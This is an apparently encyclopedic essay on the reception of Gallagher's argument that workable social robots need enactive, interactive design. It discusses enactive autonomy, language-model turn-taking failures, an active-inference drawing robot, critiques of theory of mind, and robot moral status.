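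Some researchers instead describe a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people each find the other hard to understand. Interaction theorists should welcome this idea, since it places the difficulty between people rather than inside one of them. Gallagher's argument about design doesn't depend on Grandin, because the kitchen example shows the limits of slow inference without her. Her career might even count slightly against his argument, as it suggests that an embodied person can accomplish a lot through explicit reasoning.

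### Thin and thick readings of "enactive principles"

On a thin reading of "enactive principles", a robot needs a body, good timing, and responses that depend on what the other person does. Engineers can build all of these into a robot. Kismet had them to some degree, and iCub learned some of them. On this reading, Gallagher's conclusion rules out a robot that makes a plan after one look and carries it out without checking again. This is a real constraint, but many roboticists would accept it without a philosophical argument.

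On a thick reading, the robot must also be autonomous in the sense of enactivism's biological strand, with needs and norms of its own. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, apply this standard to the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use three conditions for autonomous agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out in 2009:

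- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity.
- Normativity: it has norms of its own, by which things can go well or badly for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: it actively regulates its dealings with its surroundings, instead of merely being pushed around by them.

Cuffari and colleagues argue that a person and a current language model cannot engage in participatory sense-making, however fluent the conversation. In their view, the model depends on people to exist and keep running, and it has no norms of its own, since engineers impose its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) from outside.

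Putting the model in a robot would not obviously change this. Kismet's designers chose its drives, and it came to no harm if nobody satisfied them. So if "enactive principles" has its thick meaning, nobody has yet built a workable social robot. That conclusion is hard to accept because "workable" is a low standard, and the kitchen example does not support it. Ana's helper has to follow her hand, but it is unclear why it would pour better if it could die from unmet needs.

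Gallagher can't simply reject the thick reading, though, because his 2010 paper with De Jaegher and Di Paolo requires both parties to a social interaction to be autonomous. If premise 1 uses "interaction" in that sense, it already includes the thick requirement, and an engineer has little reason to accept the premise. If the word only means that each party responds to the other, the premise is plausible for a robot like Ana's, but the argument supports only the thin conclusion.

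### Robots that talk through language models

Language models let engineers easily make a robot talk, but studies of text chat show where such talk can break down. Cuffari and colleagues discuss a 2026 study in which Rasenberg, Fischer and Dingemanse analysed the chat logs of early ChatGPT users. People often began with a preparatory remark, for example that they would supply the necessary files. A human listener would take this as a sign to wait, but ChatGPT immediately produced a long and unhelpful answer. Users called this "rushing" and tried hard to prevent it. In a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 failed to clarify, acknowledge and follow up as expert human listeners did, and responded as if a common understanding had already been established.

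These are failures of turn-taking and of repair, which means noticing and fixing misunderstandings as they arise. Gallagher would expect them from a system that answers finished messages instead of taking part while the other person is still making their point. Cuffari and colleagues call the result "susceptive sense-making", in which the human does all the work of making the exchange meaningful.

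Someone typing at a desk can put up with this, but Ana, holding a full cup in a weak hand, can't stop to compose a better prompt. Delays also cause more trouble in a robot. Broz and colleagues cite an experiment by Koizumi and others in which people rated a robot negatively because of delays and gaps in its responses.

However, the chat logs come from early systems, and an engineer may be able to train a model to wait or to ask. Cuffari and colleagues themselves describe conversation with current chatbots as indistinguishable, on the surface, from conversation with a human. Millions of people use these chatbots for advice, work and company, so they are workable by most ordinary standards, even though they have no body and no enactive autonomy. This counts against any general claim that useful social exchange requires enactive design, but much less against a claim about robots, since a chatbot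 doesn't have to follow a hand or pour from a pot.

If engineers do cure the rushing, Gallagher could say that they have added an enactive principle, but then every improvement in responsiveness would confirm his thesis. A fair test would use a robot whose language model interprets the scene and plans a complete action, which the robot then carries out without adjusting. If this robot helped unfamiliar people at a table as well as one that adjusted to them throughout, even the thin version of the thesis would be false.

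## Use of the argument in human-robot interaction and robot ethics

Few authors have taken up the argument of "You and I, Robot" directly. The University of Hertfordshire's repository records nine citations of the article in the Scopus database, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, records five. Roboticists and ethicists more often cite Gallagher's general work on how people understand each other, especially "The practice of mind", a 2001 paper that contrasts interaction theory with theory theory and simulation theory. Gallagher wanted engineers to be able to accept his conclusion about design without accepting interaction theory, but most of these roboticists and ethicists start from interaction theory, or something close to it, and ask what follows for robots.

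### Citations of the article and its forerunner

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists two works that cite the article. In *The time is ripe for robopsychology* (2022), Krägeloh, Bharatharaj and colleagues checked the names of 127 branches and interest groups of psychology, found that none mentioned robots, and proposed a new branch. They cite Gallagher only when discussing what to call it, and don't discuss his thesis about design. They say he uses "robot psychology" to mean a robot's understanding of its own propositional attitudes (states such as believing or wanting something), which would be its equivalent of folk psychology. The phrase may come from his discussion of simulation, since a robot that used itself as a model of Ana would be applying its own psychology to her.

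Cibotaru (2024), in *For a contextualist and content-related understanding*, looks for the difference between human and artificial intelligence in the context of human life and the content of human concepts. She argues that the two intelligences could be distinct even if they had the same essence. Her work is only distantly related to designing social robots, but her emphasis on context has something in common with Gallagher's hermeneutical background.

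The 2007 forerunner has also attracted little attention. By July 2024 Crossref listed six works citing it, including one by Gallagher himself and a survey of blockchain in robotics. Two of the others are by Travis Wiltshire, Stephen Fiore and colleagues, who asked in 2013 and 2017 how to give robots the social abilities they would need in human teams. Because theorists disagree about social cognition, Wiltshire and his colleagues combined ideas from several theories. Gallagher had rejected hybrids of theory theory and simulation theory, but a hybrid that includes interaction is a different proposal. Such a hybrid would suit the kitchen example, in which a robot that only coordinated its movements with Ana's would have helped her drink turpentine.

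### A robot that draws a macaw

Chame, Ahmadi and Tani (2020), in *A Hybrid Human-Neurorobotics Approach to Primary Intersubjectivity via Active Inference*, tried to build a robot based on interaction theory. They cite four other works that Gallagher wrote or co-wrote, but not "You and I, Robot". They wanted to study primary intersubjectivity, the responsiveness found in young infants, with a machine as one partner. Their robot is virtual, a red dot that a neural network moves on a computer screen.

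The researchers taught the network to trace seven closed loops, each outlining part of a young macaw, such as its beak or belly. It learned to draw each loop repeatedly, but the researchers did not teach it to switch from one loop to another.

The network continually predicts how the dot will move and compares its prediction with what happens. When the two differ, it can revise its internal state, which may lead it to start a different loop. It can also move the dot so that the prediction comes true, which neuroscientists call active inference. Both responses reduce a quantity called free energy:

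F = D(q ‖ p) − E_q[log P(x | z)]

Here x is the movement the network senses and z is its internal state. The distribution p gives the network's predicted states, and q gives its states after it takes the movement into account. The first term measures how far q departs from p, and the second is larger when the new state predicts the movement badly. The designers set the weight of the first term before training. If they set it high, the robot tends to stick to its own loop whatever its partner does, and if they set it too low, the robot moves erratically.

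In the experiment, a person could take hold of the dot by pressing a key and moving the mouse. While the person held it, the program placed the dot at a weighted average of the person's chosen position and the network's, with the person's counting for nine-tenths. Chame and colleagues compare this to a mother gently moving her baby's hand to get a response. The person tried to lead the robot through the parts of the bird in any order.

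They ran the experiment several times and reported the most interesting trial, which lasted about three minutes and twenty seconds. The person intervened eight times and got the robot to switch to the intended part six times, for example from the head to the beak. On the fourth attempt, the person tried to lead the robot from the eye to the neck, but it went to the left wing. The person then tried again to lead it to the neck and succeeded. The last attempt, from the right wing to the left, failed.

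Chame and colleagues describe this coordination as a form of understanding in which neither partner infers the other's hidden goals. They suggest that a baby might sense her mother's intention in a similar way, from how little her mother's movements surprise her.

One selected trial with a dot is limited evidence for this conclusion. The robot's successes may also have had little to do with the person's intentions. Chame and colleagues point out that the network's internal representation connects some loops but not others, and they expect switching between unconnected loops to be harder. If the robot fails to reach the left wing for this reason, the failure is not a misunderstanding of the person.

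Chame and colleagues also did not test a robot that explicitly infers the person's goal, the comparison that would matter most to a theory theorist. To measure whether the person and the robot were aiming at the same part, they trained a second network to recognise the part from half a second of movement. An engineer could have put this network inside the robot and programmed the robot to infer the person's goal and switch accordingly. The trial suggests that a robot can coordinate with a person without explicitly inferring goals, but Gallagher's thesis is about what else a robot that does infer them would need.

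### Jung's alternative to theory of mind

Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, extends the criticism to robotics as a whole. He uses "theory of mind" broadly, for any attempt to explain and predict behaviour from hidden mental states, so his criticism covers both theory theory and simulation theory. Suppose someone walking towards you in a hallway raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the standard picture, you recognise a wave, infer that the person wants to greet you, and wave back. Jung thinks much of social robotics relies on this picture even when nobody mentions theory of mind. He identifies three assumptions behind it and proposes an alternative to each.

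| Assumption | What engineers build as a result | What Jung proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside-out: meaning starts in hidden mental states, which cause behaviour | Models of people's beliefs and emotions, and robots that express inner states | Models of which action the situation makes appropriate next |
| Mentalizing: making sense of behaviour requires inference rather than interaction | Systems that take in data, interpret it and then respond | Robots that can enter an interaction, keep it going and repair it |
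| Sufficiency: a passive observer has everything needed to interpret behaviour | Gestures with fixed meanings, and software that sorts behaviour into set categories | Actions whose meaning depends partly on how the other person responds |

His example for the first row is saying "thank you". People say it because a favour calls for it, and an observer can understand why without working out whether they feel grateful. The third row applies to the wave in the hallway. A raised hand is likely to be a greeting, but what the two people do next settles that it was one.

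Jung concludes that a robot should treat its actions partly as ways to get information. He borrows the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's 1994 distinction between pragmatic actions, which change the world towards a goal, and epistemic actions, which reveal information. A robot that moves the teapot closer to Ana does both, because it saves her a stretch and helps the robot find out whether she wants more tea. The robot then has to wait for her reaction and be ready to correct itself.

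Jung draws his view of interaction mainly from participatory sense-making and from ethnomethodology and conversation analysis, in which sociologists study how people make their actions intelligible to each other. He relies less on Gallagher, citing only the 2001 paper, as one of several challenges to theory of mind and for the idea that understanding people is an embodied practice. He credits theory of mind with major advances in robotics but predicts that robots built on it will reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle. He presents no experiment to support the prediction.

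Jung's examples of the alternative are less clear-cut than he suggests. He argues that language models produce sensible replies by predicting what comes next, without inferring mental states. But predicting what people will write may well require tracking what they believe and want, even if nobody programmed the model to do so. He also concedes that robots using these models still interpret behaviour as uninvolved observers.

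Jung's favoured example is a self-driving car that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues described in 2016. The car accounts for how its movements will affect a human driver, so it can edge into a lane and let the driver respond. Jung presents this as modelling social dynamics rather than internal states. However, Sadigh and colleagues predicted the driver's response by assuming that the driver plans to get what he or she wants, and they estimated those wants from examples of human driving. The car therefore combines participation with a model of the driver's preferences. This fits Gallagher's thesis better than Jung's case for replacing theory of mind, because Gallagher lets engineers keep theory of mind as long as they put it in a robot that interacts. Jung himself says that such methods so far work only for specific tasks, such as changing lanes or handing over an object.

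### Joint interaction and moral status

Schleidgen and Friedrich (2022), in *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics*, use Gallagher's account to argue that people and robots do not yet interact jointly. In their view, joint interaction requires each party to understand the other well enough for the purpose at hand. People readily treat robots as if they had feelings, but this isn't enough, because it is a one-sided projection of human traits onto the machine. Schleidgen and Friedrich therefore examine whether a robot could satisfy any of several theories of understanding.

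A robot could easily meet the standard of the theory they associate with cybernetics, which treats communication as the accurate transmission of information. They reject that theory as too crude because it leaves out meaning. To meet the much higher standard of theory theory or simulation theory, a robot would need a range of complex mental states, including desires and emotions, along with either a psychological theory or the ability to simulate other people.

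Schleidgen and Friedrich then turn to Gallagher, citing works from 2001, 2008 and 2020 but not "You and I, Robot". In their summary, he thinks we can perceive even some of people's beliefs directly, by hearing what they say, because part of our thinking takes place in speech. If people could engage with robots in the embodied, enactive way he describes, joint interaction would be possible. But engineers would have to make robots embodied and enactive "in the very same sense as humans", and Schleidgen and Friedrich consider it an open question whether engineers can do this.

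They conclude that, at least for now, it is not legitimate to speak of joint interaction between humans and robots. From this they infer that we should not have moral expectations of robots, and that we are not justified in treating them as moral subjects, who can have responsibilities, or as moral patients, whose treatment matters for their own sake.

The requirement that robots be enactive in the same sense as humans is stronger than the thin reading of Gallagher's design thesis, which engineers can already meet to some degree. Schleidgen and Friedrich also need more than an open question to show that no robot currently qualifies. The thick reading could support that conclusion, since no existing robot has needs of its own, but then they would have to explain why a robot that pours Ana's tea must meet that standard for the two to do something together.

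Their moral conclusion has a bigger gap. A newborn calf can't carry out a joint task with a farmer, but the farmer can still wrong it by hurting it. Whether a robot is a moral patient seems to depend on whether anything can be good or bad for it, not on whether it can interact jointly. Schleidgen and Friedrich's view of moral expectations is better supported. If the robot lets Ana's tea go cold, she can reasonably complain to the manufacturer, but she has no reason to resent the robot as she might resent Ben.

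The philosopher Johanna Seibt would allow that Ana and the robot interact socially to some degree. She has called for a concept of asymmetric sociality for social interactions in which one party lacks the capacities required for normative agency (roughly, the ability to follow norms and answer for what one does). Seibt distinguishes ways in which a robot can simulate an action, and thinks they produce different degrees of sociality.

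Schleidgen and Friedrich reject this proposal on moral grounds, arguing that it would either lower our moral standards to suit robots or create a double standard for what counts as joint interaction. But people play with dogs without expecting them to keep promises, and this hasn't lowered the standards they apply to one another. Words like "partner" could mislead people about what a robot can do, but that is a reason to explain the differences in degree rather than deny them.

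Seibt and her colleagues later introduced the related idea of sociomorphing. People anthropomorphise a robot when they imagine that it has human capacities, whereas they sociomorph when they perceive social capacities that it really has, even if these are unlike human ones. Suppose Ana moves her hand near the robot arm because it has always stopped for her. She is relying on what the robot does, without needing to imagine that it cares about her wrist. In such a case, the human is not only projecting. Interaction theorists should find this description natural, since they already think that understanding often begins with what we can perceive.

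### Fuchs on the robot Sophia

Fuchs (2022) argues in *Understanding Sophia?* that no robot could ever be a partner in mutual understanding. Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, makes eye contact, displays about 60 emotional signals and has joked about the English weather on a talk show. Fuchs accepts that we can understand its sentences as information but denies that there is anyone there for us to understand.

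When a friend asks you for a hammer, you grasp what he wants and that he is addressing you and means you to understand. He is aware of you in the same way. Fuchs thinks this second-person relation depends on what he calls conviviality, a shared form of life. People are born, grow, need food and warmth, and die, and against this background they take each other to be conscious from the start. He cites Gallagher's 2001 paper for the contrast with theory of mind, under which we would have to infer that others are conscious.

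Fuchs argues that a robot cannot share this form of life because it is not alive. He believes that feeling arises when a living thing registers how well its metabolism is keeping it alive, whereas a robot only needs to recharge its batteries. Fuchs therefore accepts the thick reading of enactivism and adds that engineers could never build a robot that satisfies it.

Some of Fuchs's evidence is out of date. He wrote that no AI system had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and that such systems failed at questions like where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York. Language models now answer such questions easily. But Fuchs had already allowed for better performance, which he would regard only as better simulation. His argument is weaker when it moves from the role of feelings in keeping animals alive to the claim that only living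 things can feel. He is right that self-regulation alone isn't enough for feeling, since a thermostat regulates temperature without feeling too warm, but this doesn't establish that feeling also requires metabolism.

Fuchs also raises a practical problem for enactive design. He observes that people involuntarily empathise with things that move expressively, though they usually remain aware that the feelings are not real. This awareness fades as machines become more lifelike. A robot arm that slows down with Ana's hand and pauses when she hesitates will probably seem more alive than one that follows a fixed plan. The responsiveness that Gallagher thinks a workable robot needs could therefore encourage the illusion that Fuchs wants to prevent. An engineer could reduce the risk by keeping the responsive arm and leaving out the tender voice Sophia uses to say that something makes it happy.

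### Gallagher's later work

In 2018 Gallagher and Micah Allen examined whether predictive models of the brain, which roboticists also use, are compatible with enactivism. These models include the free-energy approach behind the macaw experiment. Chame and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for the view that some versions confine cognition to the individual while others fit the biological strand of enactivism. An engineer could therefore use a predictive network without giving up enactive principles, depending on how the network is connected to the robot's body and surroundings.

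In the introduction to his 2023 book *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, Gallagher includes robotics, along with psychology and neuroscience, among the fields that inform embodied cognition. He treats robots there as a source of ideas about how minds work, whereas in "You and I, Robot" he used theories of mind to guide the design of robots.
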